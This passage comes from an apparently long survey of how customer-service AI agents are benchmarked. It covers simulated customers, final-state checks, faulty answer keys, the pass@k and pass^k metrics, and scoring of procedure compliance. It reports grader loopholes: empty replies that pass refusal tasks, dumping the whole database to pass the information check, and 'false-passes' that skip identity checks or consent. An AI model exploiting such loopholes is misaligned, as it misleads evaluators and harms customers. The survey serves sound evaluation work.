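where *hᵢ* and *sᵢ* are the agent's success rates with people and with simulated customers at level *i*, and *wᵢ* is the share of human conversations at that level. The error was 11.7 points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 for AAVE speakers.

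The researchers also report that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks. With US participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they chose tasks that the agent had failed in all five simulated runs, then used the same runs as the simulator's score. The agent probably failed some of those tasks by chance and would have done better on a sixth run with any customer, simulated or human. The comparison between dialects is more reliable because both groups faced the same tasks.

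The reasons for failure also differed. In the 45 failed conversations of each kind that the researchers read, the customer alone caused 62.2% of the failures with people but only 40.0% with simulated customers. A developer who studied only simulated failures would therefore spend too much time on the agent's own mistakes and too little on helping it handle confused customers.

A new prompt telling the simulated customer to be less polite also had mixed effects. The customer's results moved closer to those of AAVE speakers and of participants in India and Kenya, but further from those of Standard American English speakers and Nigerians.

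### Keeping to the instructions

A simulated customer can also fail by ignoring its instructions. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) checked for this on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, with seven models as customers and GPT-5.5 as the agent. For each task, a language model turned the customer's private instructions into about six criteria, such as not giving a phone number before the agent asks for it. The simulated customer passed an episode only if it met every criterion.

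The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on who played the customer. On retail tasks alone, the range was almost 30 percentage points. The customer broke at least one of its own instructions in 24.4% of the episodes that the agent completed successfully.

The most common fault was giving information too early. One customer with a phone problem opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way" and his number. This changed the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average, whereas straying from the goal lowered it by 52. But successful agents made about one fewer tool call when the customer had volunteered information, so an episode could count as a success even though the agent had skipped part of the work. If the customer who wants a refund said in her first message that she had an economy ticket, no insurance and no medical reason, the episode would become almost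 as easy as the single-turn question.

The true rate of broken instructions may be higher than Jain and Sandhu report. Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote the criteria and graded the conversations against them. When the researchers used a program to check the telecom tasks, they found 54 conversations in which the customer had skipped a required step, such as changing a setting on the phone. Claude had passed 23 of these on every criterion.

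The study measures how closely the simulated customer follows instructions rather than how realistically it behaves, and the two can conflict. Many of the human failures in *Lost in Simulation* happened because people did not follow the task sheet exactly, and a simulated customer that followed its instructions perfectly would never test an agent in that way.

### Customers who change their goal

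Most τ-bench customers want the same thing from start to finish. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) has 315 banking, airline and retail tasks and uses five customer personas. In most of the tasks, the customer moves from one goal to another. In one banking task, Taylor Johnson first wants her card unlocked and then wants to dispute a $149.99 charge. The simulated customer moves to the next goal after four messages about the same goal, after a helpful step, or when the agent asks whether there is anything else.

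An agent counts as recovering from a change of goal if it acknowledges the new goal and doesn't hand the customer over to a human. On the new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of the changes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. Gemini often continued with the old plan for several turns. An agent can recover without achieving the new goal, and Claude had the best overall score on these tasks, 69.9% against GPT-4o's 59.5%, on a measure that gives partial credit.

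These changes of goal are fairly easy for an agent to follow. Rana and colleagues fixed the order of the goals in advance, and the customer often announces the switch. Taylor Johnson has a second errand rather than a change of mind. An agent would find it harder to notice that a customer had quietly given up on a refund and begun asking about later flights. The personas are also mild, and none lies or tries to push the agent into breaking the rules.

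### Rerunning a subset with people

Zhou and colleagues still suggest using simulators for the first comparison of agents, because they are fast, repeatable and good enough for broad comparisons. They suggest then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that covers every line of business and includes both easy and hard cases. The report should state whether the agents' ranking stayed the same. Running several simulators also helps, since a ranking that holds for all of them doesn't depend on one model's quirks, although the models may have some quirks in common.

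The check on the ranking matters because neither study with human customers compared agents. Each paired people with only one agent, GPT-5.2 in one study and GPT-4o in the other. The studies show that tests with simulated customers can give the wrong success rate for an agent, but an error that raised every agent's score equally would not change the ranking.

The subset can't be very small. If two agents each succeed about 65% of the time, the difference between them has a standard error of about 9.5 points with 50 human conversations per agent. An observed gap of 10 points would need about 175 conversations per agent to pass the usual threshold for statistical significance, or somewhat fewer if both agents attempt the same tasks.

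## Checking the end result and whether it repeats

When a conversation ends in τ-bench, a program checks the business records to determine whether the agent succeeded. This check is fast and always gives the same result for the same records, but it passes some agents that did no work. One success is weak evidence that the agent will succeed again, so researchers run each task several times.

### Comparing the records with a goal state

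For every task, Yao and colleagues specified the state the database should be in at the end. If the customer also wants to know something, such as the amount of a refund, they listed the information the agent has to give. The reward for an episode is

*r* = *r*₁ × *r*₂,

where *r*₁ is 1 if the final database is identical to the goal state, and *r*₂ is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information. Otherwise each factor is 0. An agent that makes the right change but leaves out a required figure therefore gets nothing.

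Lookups and failed tool calls don't change the database, so agents can reach the goal state in different ways. But if an agent exchanges the right keyboard and also changes another customer's address, the final database doesn't match the goal state and the agent fails.

The program doesn't check the agent's steps, so an agent that makes a correct cancellation without first getting the customer's consent can still pass.

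### Passing without doing anything

The customer with the economy ticket has no right to a refund, so the goal state in her case is the same as the initial state. An agent that politely refuses and explains why leaves the records unchanged, but so does an agent that never answers her. The program therefore gives both agents the same result.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that returned only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks (about 19 of 50) and 6% of the retail tasks (about 7 of 115). An agent running on GPT-4o had scored only 35% on the airline tasks.

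They also found that an agent can pass the check on its messages in some tasks by printing the entire database. In 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, the required information is text copied word for word from the database, and the program only checks that this text appears somewhere in the messages.

Zhu and colleagues describe the first flaw as overestimating performance by 38%. That is right for the silent agent, but subtracting 38 points from other agents' scores would be a mistake, because an agent that looks up the booking and correctly refuses deserves its pass. An agent that gives in fails the task. GPT-4o's 35% amounts to 17 or 18 tasks, fewer than the 19 that call for no change, so it must have changed records it should have left alone.

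The larger problem is that one score mixes two skills. Suppose one agent correctly leaves the records alone in 90% of the tasks that call for no change but completes only 40% of the others. A second agent gives in and changes the records in half of the no-change tasks but completes 65% of the others. Both score 59% on the airline tasks, although an airline worried about improper refunds would much prefer the first. Testers could show the difference by reporting separate scores for the two groups of tasks, alongside the score of an agent that does nothing.

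Zhu and colleagues turned such findings into a checklist for benchmark designers. Its main points about checking results are that:

- the goal should cover every state a successful agent could reach;
- the comparison should include records the agent was supposed to leave alone;
- the goal should be complex enough that a trivial change cannot match it;
- a text search should allow for negation, since "not refundable" contains "refundable";
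- an agent should not be able to pass by guessing or by listing every possible answer.

They also recommend writing an automatic solver to prove that each task is possible, and looking into odd results, such as agents failing the easy tasks.

When the checklist was applied to ten well-known agent benchmarks, seven had flaws in how they judged success, and seven had tasks that an agent could pass without the skill in question or fail despite having it. Some of the errors made agents look worse than they were. In the browser section of OSWorld, which tests agents on ordinary computer work, 13 of the 46 tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score by 28 points.

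### Wrong answer keys

The goal state can also be wrong. *SABER* (2025), a study from Amazon, found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which keeps the other 26, describes the errors. Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details. Others required the agent to cancel a flight that the policy forbids cancelling, or to issue a compensation certificate when the conditions for one were not met. Some instructions were ambiguous, and some requests concerned dates that had already passed.

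*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' results on the full airline set and on the 26 clean tasks. All the agents were considerably more accurate on the clean set. Their confidence also matched their results better, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident when a faulty answer key marks it wrong. But their results were not reliably more consistent across repeated attempts, so faulty keys explain some of the low scores but probably not the variation between attempts.

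Sierra, which maintains Yao and colleagues' benchmark, released a repaired version called τ³-bench in March 2026. The repairs drew on Amazon's audit and on outside contributions, including several from Anthropic. According to the README of the code repository, *tau2 bench*, there were more than 75 task fixes. Sierra removed incorrect expected actions, clarified instructions, fixed impossible constraints and added missing fallback behavior. It also reports tightening the evaluation criteria but doesn't mention the agent that does nothing, which may still pass tasks that end in a refusal.

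Repairs like these may change agents' scores more than their ranking. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line work. After the repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their order hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958). The same may not hold for τ-bench, because a key that requires a forbidden cancellation gives an advantage to agents that break the rules, whereas a task that nobody can pass lowers every agent's score equally.

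Newer audits also examine how much of the policy the tasks test. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) had language models read each task and score, from 1 to 10, how well the expected behavior fits the customer's request and the policy. The models also listed the policy rules that each request conflicts with. As a check, the researchers swapped the expected behaviors of some tasks, and the scores for fit with the request fell as they swapped more.

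They then applied the method to the 50 airline tasks of τ³-bench. The average scores for fit were low, between 3.5 and 5.3, but this is weak evidence of remaining errors because the method penalizes a task for leaving out steps that the policy requires, and τ³-bench usually specifies only the final outcome. The coverage result is more useful. Only 31% or 46% of the policy rules, depending on which model judged, had at least three tasks in which the customer asked for something the rule forbids, so an agent could ignore many of the other rules without lowering its score much.

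### A stricter check

Microsoft gives an example of a failure that its benchmark, Thinkingbox, is meant to catch. An agent confirms a guest's special request for a hotel booking, and the transcript looks like a success. But the booking's special-requests field is still empty, and the guest would find out only at check-in.

Li and colleagues built Thinkingbox's 507 tasks from confidential records of real support cases, replacing all the people and companies with invented ones. The tasks cover an online shop, hotel bookings, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. After each attempt, the software compares the final records with the goal state field by field. The verdict is a product of yes-or-no checks:

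*V* = *c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₘ

Each *c* is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't, so a single failed check fails the whole attempt. The checks cover the final records and the side effects (all the lasting changes the agent made along the way). For example, an agent fails if it refunds the right item but also opens a duplicate support ticket.

For 30 of the tasks, a language model also checks the agent's last reply, for example to confirm that the agent did not reveal a hotel's confidential classification. In the other 477 tasks, the reply does not affect the verdict, so an agent can make the right change, describe it wrongly to the customer and still pass. Li and colleagues accepted this gap because a language model's judgments vary and they wanted the main score to be repeatable.

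Before accepting a task, reviewers had to confirm that an agent that did nothing would fail it. Many tasks include a support ticket that must have the right status at the end, so the program has something to check even when the agent should refuse. MiniMax-M2.5, the lowest-scoring model, passed only 0.19% of its attempts, which suggests that few tasks can be passed by doing nothing.

Thinkingbox is less conversational than its design suggests. Li and colleagues audited the simulated customer in 15,000 conversations, and in 39% of them the customer wrote nothing after the opening request. The share for the whole benchmark is probably higher, because they sampled only from cases where at least one agent had received a follow-up message. Claude Opus 5 received 527 follow-up messages in 1,000 conversations but made about ten tool calls per attempt. So for the strongest agents, the long chains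 of actions are harder than the long conversations.

### How the failed attempts went wrong

In one failed attempt, a bank employee with read-only access to an administration panel asked for permission to make changes because he had just been promoted. The agent looked up the policy, which said to treat a change of access level as a new access request. It then tried to grant the new level directly, but the tool returned an error because the employee already had access to the panel. The agent never got past the error, although it told him he qualified.

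Most failures are unrecovered tool errors like this one. Li and colleagues sorted the rest into three types, shown here with their share of the average model's failures:

- wrong change (10.3%): the agent changed the records, but not as the task required;
- incomplete resolution (7.0%): the agent tried to act but left a question open, contradicted itself or skipped a required confirmation;
- no change (2.9%): the agent found the information it needed but never made the required change.

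The researchers gave each failed attempt only one label and checked for tool errors first, so an attempt in which the agent ignored an error and then updated the wrong record counts only as a tool error. Agents therefore left wrong data behind much more often than the 10.3% suggests. A separate analysis of 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models compared the final records with the goal state directly. In 78% of these attempts at least one field had a wrong value, in 43% the agent had made a change the task did not call for, and in 25% a required change was missing.

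In the same analysis, most failed attempts showed outward signs of success. In 81% of them, the agent had finished normally and had called at least one tool that changes records. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no explicit error. If every real success showed all three signs, a grader that relied on them would have reported a success rate of 79% instead of the actual 34%.

### Measuring repeated attempts

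Testers who run a task *n* times and count *c* successes can summarize the results in three ways:

- pass@1 is the average success rate of a single attempt, *c*/*n*;
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds;
- pass^k is the chance that all *k* attempts succeed.

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench. The standard estimates for one task are

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

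pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Testers then average the results over all tasks.

Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts and *k* is 4. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight, and 15 of them contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or about 0.21. Only two attempts failed, so any four include at least one success, and pass@4 is 1. The same eight attempts give a score of 21% if all four chosen attempts must succeed and 100% if only one must.

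Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power overestimates pass^4 on average. If an agent's true success rate is 75%, its true pass^4 is 0.75⁴ = 0.32, but the rate observed in any eight attempts can be higher or lower than 75%. When the observed rate is too high, the fourth power raises the estimate by more than it lowers it when the rate is too low by the same amount. Over many sets of eight attempts, this method would average 0.39, while the counting formula would average 0.32.

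On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-4o's success rate was about 61% for one attempt and about 25% for succeeding eight times in a row on the same task. If it had had a 61% chance on every task, the second figure would have been only 2%, so its chances must have differed a lot from task to task.

### Twenty attempts at each task

Thinkingbox shows this pattern in more detail because Li and colleagues ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task, for a total of 10,140 conversations per model. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass@1, at 66.50%, and a pass^20 of 47.53%. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, had a pass@1 of 51.70%, a pass@20 of 89.35% and a pass^20 of 10.93%.

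These pass^20 figures are not quite comparable because they probably come from different formulas. Li and colleagues chose the shortcut formula because the counting formula gives 0 for any task with fewer than *k* successes, which hides differences between weak agents. When *k* equals the number of attempts, the counting formula gives the share of tasks the agent passed every time. For Qwen that is 38 of 507 tasks, or 7.5%, well below the published 10.93%. Opus 5's published 47.53% is exactly 241 of 507. The shortcut could give that figure only if Opus 5 had no tasks with 17, 18 or 19 successes, so the researchers probably used the count for Opus 5. The table uses counts for every model.

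| Model | pass@1 | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

If Opus 5 had had a 66.5% chance of passing each task, it would have passed all 20 attempts at a given task only about 0.03% of the time. It actually passed almost half of the tasks on every attempt and never passed about a fifth of them. Its results were mixed on the remaining 160 tasks, where it passed about 60% of its attempts. Qwen's results were mixed on 415 tasks.

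GPT-5.4 is seven points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on pass@1, but the number of tasks passed on every attempt was nearly twice as high for Astra. Which agent is better for a business depends on how the business handles failures. If both received the benchmark's mix of requests, GPT-5.4 would fail fewer customers, because the expected number of failures depends only on pass@1. Astra's failures would be easier to manage, because more of them fall on tasks it never completes. If a company could recognize those requests in advance, it could send them to a human. It can do much less about requests that the agent handles correctly only some of the time.

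A high pass@k is useful mainly when someone can check the attempts and keep a good one, as programmers can with code that has tests. It is less useful to a customer, who gets only one attempt from the agent.

Benchmark designers, though, can use pass@20 to check whether their tasks can be passed. Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 tasks at least once, so at most 31 are impossible. That means at least 75 of the 106 tasks that Opus 5 never passed are possible. A pass doesn't prove that the answer key is right, however, because an agent could occasionally match a wrong one by luck.

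### Where the variation comes from

The agents in Thinkingbox chose their words with an ordinary amount of randomness, and the simulated customer's wording varied too, so some of the inconsistency may come from the customer. Li and colleagues also counted technical errors as failures. Rare errors hardly affect pass@1, but a fault that randomly ruined 1% of attempts would lower even a perfect agent's pass^20 to 82%.

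As with the split instructions, reducing randomness does not solve the problem of inconsistent results. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in the clean τ-bench airline set and in GAIA, a test of general assistants. They set randomness to zero for models that allowed it. They measured consistency as the average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of successful attempts. The measure is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 if it succeeds at each task exactly half the time.

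Consistency was still low for every model, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. True consistency may be slightly lower than measured, because with only five attempts, even an agent with a random 50% chance of success on each attempt would score about 0.2 on average. Unlike pass^k, this measure gives full credit to an agent that fails a task every time, so it is useful only alongside a success rate.

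The study covered models up to mid-2026, but not Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra. In Thinkingbox, these two left far fewer tasks uncertain than GPT-5.4 did, which suggests that some developers have made progress. But some new models, such as Kimi-K3 and Qwen3.8-27B, do not show this progress.

### Limits of repetition

Repeating tasks does not make up for having too few of them. Opus 5's pass@1 has a 95% confidence interval of 62.8% to 70.2%, even though it is based on 10,140 conversations. The standard error is 1.9 points, but it would have been about half a point if every conversation had tested a different task. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from which 507 tasks happened to be in the benchmark, so a hundred more attempts at each would barely reduce it. The average scores are therefore too imprecise to distinguish Opus 5 from GPT-5.4, although the two models differ widely in how many tasks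 they passed every time.

An agent can succeed in 20 out of 20 trials and still have a noticeable failure rate. An agent that completes a task 86% of the time has about a 5% chance of 20 successes in a row. If a thousand customers brought it that request, it would fail about 140 of them.

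## Scoring whether the procedure was followed

A final-state check covers only the business records after an episode, so testers must also score the conversation to catch a skipped step, such as asking for consent. This score measures task-flow compliance, which is how far the agent carried out the steps of the prescribed procedure in the right order. Some benchmarks deduct points for each missed step, while others fail the whole episode if the agent misses one. An agent that never checks a caller's identity can therefore do quite well on the first kind of benchmark but fails on the second.

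### Turning a procedure into a checklist

VoiceAgentEval uses a graded checklist. Each of its 30 kinds of call has its own written procedure, and Xu and colleagues turn it into a checklist in five steps:

1. A language model breaks the procedure into separate steps and branches.
2. It rewrites them as criteria that a judge can assess, for example that the agent asked for the customer's registered phone number.
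3. Automatic checks look for parts of the procedure that no criterion covers and for criteria that overlap. If they find too many of either, the software repairs the list.
4. The software gives each criterion its prerequisites, meaning the steps that have to come first.
5. Experts in the line of business review the list and correct it by hand.

The third step matters because an agent loses no points for skipping a part of the procedure that no criterion covers, and loses points twice for one omission when criteria overlap.

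After the call, an LLM judge (a language model that scores conversations against written criteria) reads the whole conversation and decides which criteria the agent met and whether it met them in the right order.

Xu and colleagues found that the automatic breakdown of the procedures into checklists matched the experts' judgment more than 95% of the time. That figure doesn't measure how often the judge is right when it marks a step as done. The paper describes the automated scores as closely aligned with expert judgment but gives no figure for the procedure scores.

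### The formulas

Let *K* be the share of key steps the agent completed, meaning those that decide whether the call succeeds. Let *A* be the share of all steps, including branches for unusual situations, and let *O* be the score for order. Then

coverage = 0.7*K* + 0.3*A*

task-flow compliance = 0.7 × coverage + 0.3*O*

Suppose an agent completes 4 of 5 key steps and 9 of 12 steps overall, and scores 0.8 for order. Its coverage is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.785, and its task-flow compliance is 0.7 × 0.785 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.79.

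Substituting one formula into the other shows what each part is worth:

task-flow compliance = 0.49*K* + 0.21*A* + 0.30*O*

A key step counts toward both *K* and *A*. With 5 key steps out of 12, missing a key step lowers the score by about 0.12 and missing any other step lowers it by about 0.02, if the order score stays the same. So an agent that skipped one key step and did everything else perfectly would score 0.88. All 12 models that Xu and colleagues tested had lower average scores for task-flow compliance, ranging from 0.71 for Kimi K2 to 0.83 for Claude Sonnet 4.

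Xu and colleagues give order a smaller weight because they consider reaching the business goal more important on these calls than following the exact sequence. They say they chose the weights by comparing automated scores with experts' evaluations, but they don't publish the comparison. Their reasoning suits a call that sells gym memberships better than a bank's call, where an identity check does little good after the agent has already discussed the account. The paper describes finance calls as having zero tolerance for errors, yet the formula uses the same weights for every line of business.

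### Marking the bank call

The paper includes an eight-step script for handling a complaint to a bank and a sample call that follows it, in which a customer named Zhang Qiang wants to know why 200 yuan left his account. Xu and colleagues published no marks for the call, so the marks below are this report's own.

| Step in the script | What the agent did | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Greet the customer and confirm his name | Followed the script almost word for word | Done |
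| 2. Apologize and show that the bank takes the complaint seriously | Apologized and said that management had assigned it to the case | Done |
| 3. Collect the details, including the transaction, the customer's loss and what he wants | Asked only when he noticed the problem and on which card | Partly done |
| 4. Give a first assessment | Suggested, late in the call, that it might be an automatic deduction | Done |
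| 5. Propose a solution: freeze the charge, investigate within three days, refund any error with interest | Promised everything except the freeze | Partly done |
| 6. Ask whether he accepts the solution, and verify his identity | Did neither | Missed |
| 7. Arrange follow-up calls and give a direct phone number and email address | Promised daily calls, but never gave the number or address | Partly done |
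| 8. Confirm the next steps and thank him | The call ended without a closing message | Missed |

The agent is courteous throughout. It apologizes, says it understands, and promises to call every morning before 10. But it never asked for the last four digits of the customer's ID card or his registered phone number, as it should have in step 6, so it promised a possible refund to someone who had given only a name and the last digits of a card.

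To turn these marks into a score, suppose that steps 3 to 6 are the key steps. The paper gives no formula for the order score, so suppose it is the share of completed steps whose preceding step the agent had already completed. If the judge counts partly done steps as done, the agent has completed three of the four key steps and six of all eight. Two of those six came too early, since the agent promised a timeline before it gave any assessment and arranged the follow-up without step 6. The order score is 0.67, and task-flow compliance is about 0.73. If the judge counts partly done steps as missed, the agent has completed one key step and three steps overall. The order score happens to be 0.67 again, but task-flow compliance falls to 0.40.

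The difference between 0.73 and 0.40 comes entirely from how the judge treats three half-finished steps. A more detailed checklist would help, because it is easier to judge whether the agent gave its phone number than whether it arranged follow-up. But the more criteria there are, the less each omission lowers the score. The more generous score, 0.73, is also within the range of the 12 models' averages, so a bank that saw only that score would have no reason to suspect that the agent had skipped the identity check.

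The judge also has only the conversation as evidence, so it can mark step 4 as done when the agent mentions its "initial findings", even if the agent looked at no records.

### Rules with a legal source

A customer calls her bank to dispute a payment she didn't authorize. If the bank requires written confirmation, Regulation E, a US rule on electronic payments, requires it to tell her so during the call and give her the address. Two agents file identical disputes for her, but only one gives this notice. A final-state check passes both, although without the notice the customer doesn't know that she still has to send a letter.

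Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) open *CXBENCH* with this example. The benchmark has 120 tasks in banking, telecommunications, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits. They call an episode a false-pass if the agent reached the right end result but broke a procedural requirement.

Yu and colleagues took 55 obligations from published regulations and, after removing duplicates, wrote 53 rule cards. Each card states the source of the obligation, when it applies, what the agent must do, what counts as evidence in the record, and how to check it. The card for the disputed payment applies if the customer reports the error orally and the bank requires written confirmation. The evidence is a message stating the requirement and the address, sent before the agent asks the customer to confirm the draft of the dispute. The regulation doesn't mention a draft, but Yu and colleagues chose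 that moment because they could find it in every episode's record.

A program checks whatever has a definite answer, such as whether events happened in the right order, whether the agent was authorized to use a tool, and whether the submitted form matches what the customer confirmed. An LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, checks the wording, such as whether the agent promised an outcome it couldn't guarantee. For each item on its checklist, the judge gives a verdict and cites the evidence. If any item fails, the agent fails on procedure, even if the judge rated the fault as minor.

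With 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the scores are

procedure = program's checks × judge's checks

success = outcome × procedure

false-pass = outcome × (1 − procedure)

### What the stricter rule found

Yu and colleagues ran seven models once on each task, which gave 840 episodes. The agents reached the right outcome in 69.3% of them, but got both the outcome and the procedure right in only 13.8%. Another 55.5% of episodes were false-passes, so four out of five episodes that would have passed a final-state check broke at least one rule.

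| Model | Right outcome | Right outcome and procedure | False-pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 77.5% | 21.7% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 20.8% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.7% | 15.0% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 70.8% | 15.0% | 55.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.5% | 13.3% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 70.8% | 8.3% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.5% | 2.5% | 60.0% |

The ranking changes when procedure is scored along with outcomes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash ties for first on outcomes but comes fifth on the combined measure, while GPT-5.4 rises from fifth to second. With 120 tasks per model, though, many of these differences could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the combined measure is 15% to 30% for GLM-5.1 and 8% to 21% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and only six of the 21 pairs of models differ significantly. The seven models include none from Anthropic or Google and none of OpenAI's GPT-6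 models, so the results don't show how well the strongest current agents follow procedures.

The gap was widest in banking, where agents reached the right outcome in 94.3% of episodes and met both standards in 5.7%. False passes were rare in healthcare because agents reached the right outcome in only 13.6% of episodes.

Agents could follow most of the rules and still have a combined success rate of 13.8%. An agent that met each of 15 independent requirements 90% of the time would meet all 15 in only 21% of episodes. The agents received policy instructions but not the full grading criteria, so some may also have failed on details that the judge's checklist spelled out more fully than their instructions.

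In one insurance episode, GPT-5.4-mini opened a review of a damaged car that might be a total loss and filed a correct form. But it had never checked whether the caller had the authority to report the claim, which is a serious omission. The judge also objected that the agent gave the required notices with its first draft and didn't properly carry them over to the corrected one. That seems a much smaller fault, but under this rule either would have been enough to fail the agent.

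### The judge's errors

The results depend heavily on the grader's judge, which alone flagged 329 of the 466 false-passes. The grader's program alone flagged 38, and both flagged the other 99.

To refine the judge, a software engineer reviewed 120 conversations by GPT-5.4-mini and decided which ones met the procedural requirements. The judge gave the same verdict on 106 (88.3%). But the engineer failed 93 of the conversations, so a judge that failed every one would still have agreed with the engineer 77.5% of the time.

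The engineer agreed with 83 of the judge's 87 failing verdicts but only 23 of its 33 passing verdicts. The judge was therefore too lenient more often than it was too strict, which suggests that the true false-pass rate is, if anything, higher than 55.5%. But Yu and colleagues used these same conversations to improve the judge, so it may do worse on new ones. They also relied on one reviewer, who was not a lawyer, and on conversations by one agent.

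GPT-6 Astra then regraded 720 of the episodes. The combined success rate rose only slightly, from 13.9% to 14.7%, and no model overtook one that had scored strictly higher. But GLM-5.1's rate rose from 21.7% to 28.3%, so the choice of judge can matter for a single model. Both judges come from OpenAI and may make some of the same errors.

Automatic graders can also miss violations that a person would spot easily. *TOD-ProcBench*, by Ghazarian, Gullapalli and colleagues, describes a shop that removes mistaken fees only for its gold and silver members. A customer with a guest membership asks about an extra fee. An existing compliance scorer gave 0.85 to a reply that refused to remove the fee, and 0.86 and 0.88 to two replies that broke the rule by agreeing to remove it. It labeled all three compliant.

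### A result that depended on the scoring rules

In the main experiment, the agent prepares a form, and the benchmark's software submits it once the customer has confirmed the details. Yu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 with the ability to submit forms itself. It reached the right outcome about as often, but its combined success rate fell from 20.8% to 0.8%, or from 25 tasks to one.

Most of the original drop came from the scoring rules, so it isn't strong evidence against letting agents submit forms. The grader still contained a rule that forbade them to do so. When the researchers removed that rule and rescored the same conversations, the agent passed nine tasks. When they removed all the checks related to submission, it passed 22, which is not significantly different from 25.

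The last comparison may be too lenient, though, because one of the removed checks was whether the customer had confirmed the form before the agent submitted it. A company that let an agent submit forms on its own would particularly want that check.

### Procedures as graphs

*SAGE* (Shi, Dai and colleagues, 2026) represents each procedure as a graph whose nodes are decisions or actions. In an online shop's refund procedure, for example, the right branch depends on the state of the product and the customer's credit level. On every turn, the agent must write a message to the customer and state how it classifies the situation, which path it is taking through the graph, and which action it chooses.

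Three LLM judges vote on the correct classification. A program then follows the graph from that classification to the one correct path and action. The procedure score for a turn is

0.4 × classification + 0.4 × path + 0.2 × action,

where classification is the share of categories the agent got right, path is the share of the correct path that appears in the agent's path, and action is 1 or 0.

This is a graded score like VoiceAgentEval's, but it shows more precisely where an agent went wrong. Across 27 models and six kinds of service, the average was 72.9% for classification and 41.7% for the action. For refunds at the online shop, the figures were 88.0% and 29.5%. Shi and colleagues conclude that models often identify the situation correctly but can't work out what the procedure requires next.

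Part of this gap comes from how the two skills are scored. An agent that gets three of four categories right receives 75% for classification, but its one mistake may send it down the wrong branch, and then it receives nothing for the action. The gap for the shop's refunds is probably too large for scoring alone to explain.

The formula is also lenient. An agent that classifies the case correctly and names the right path but chooses the wrong action still gets 80% of the points. Since the path score doesn't penalize extra steps, an agent that listed every point in the graph would get full marks for its path.

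SAGE also provides systematic evidence of the problem in the bank call, where the agent was polite but skipped the identity check. As the simulated customers became more hostile, the average procedure score fell from 69.2 to 59.8, while the conversation quality score fell only from 63.1 to 61.2. A company that checked only for courtesy would hardly notice that its agent was making more mistakes. Most of the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models' scores may fall less.

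### Procedures as code

*SOPBench* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) needs no judge because each procedure is also written as a computer program. The agent reads the procedure in ordinary language, and the program determines what the agent should have done. The benchmark has more than 900 cases in seven kinds of customer service.

One procedure, for booking a driving test, requires the agent to verify that the customer is at least 16 and has passed the knowledge test. According to the benchmark's first version, *AgentOrca*, an agent passes a case only if it meets three conditions:

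- it never takes an action that the rules forbid in that customer's situation;
- the final records match those that the program produces;
- it makes every required check before it acts.

Under the third condition, an agent fails if it gets the right result without making the required checks. For example, if the customer is 30 and has passed the knowledge test, an agent that books the driving test without checking either fact does nothing forbidden and leaves the right records. It still fails, because it would have done the same for a 15-year-old. In the first version's results, missing or misplaced checks were the most common type of error.

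In the expanded version, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o4-mini did best, while other strong models of early 2025 passed 30% to 50% of cases. In the first version, GPT-4o's pass rate on healthcare tasks fell from 81.7% to 53.0% when a simulated customer kept trying to talk it into breaking the rules.

Scoring with code gives the same result every time and avoids an LLM judge's mistakes, but it can only check what the agent did with its tools. Code can check whether the agent looked up the customer's age, but not whether it explained the Regulation E notice clearly, so CXBench also needs a judge. The standard version of the driving-test case also involves little conversation, because the agent gets the whole request at the start and the customer adds nothing later.

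### Shortcuts and legal duties

One objection to all these scores is that they penalize sensible departures from the procedure. When the bank's agent goes through its scripted apology, Zhang Qiang replies, "Don't just say all that useless stuff." Skipping the apology might serve such an impatient customer better, but the agent would lose points for step 2. The script also puts the identity check after the proposed solution, so an agent that verified his identity at the start would protect his account better but could lose points for order.

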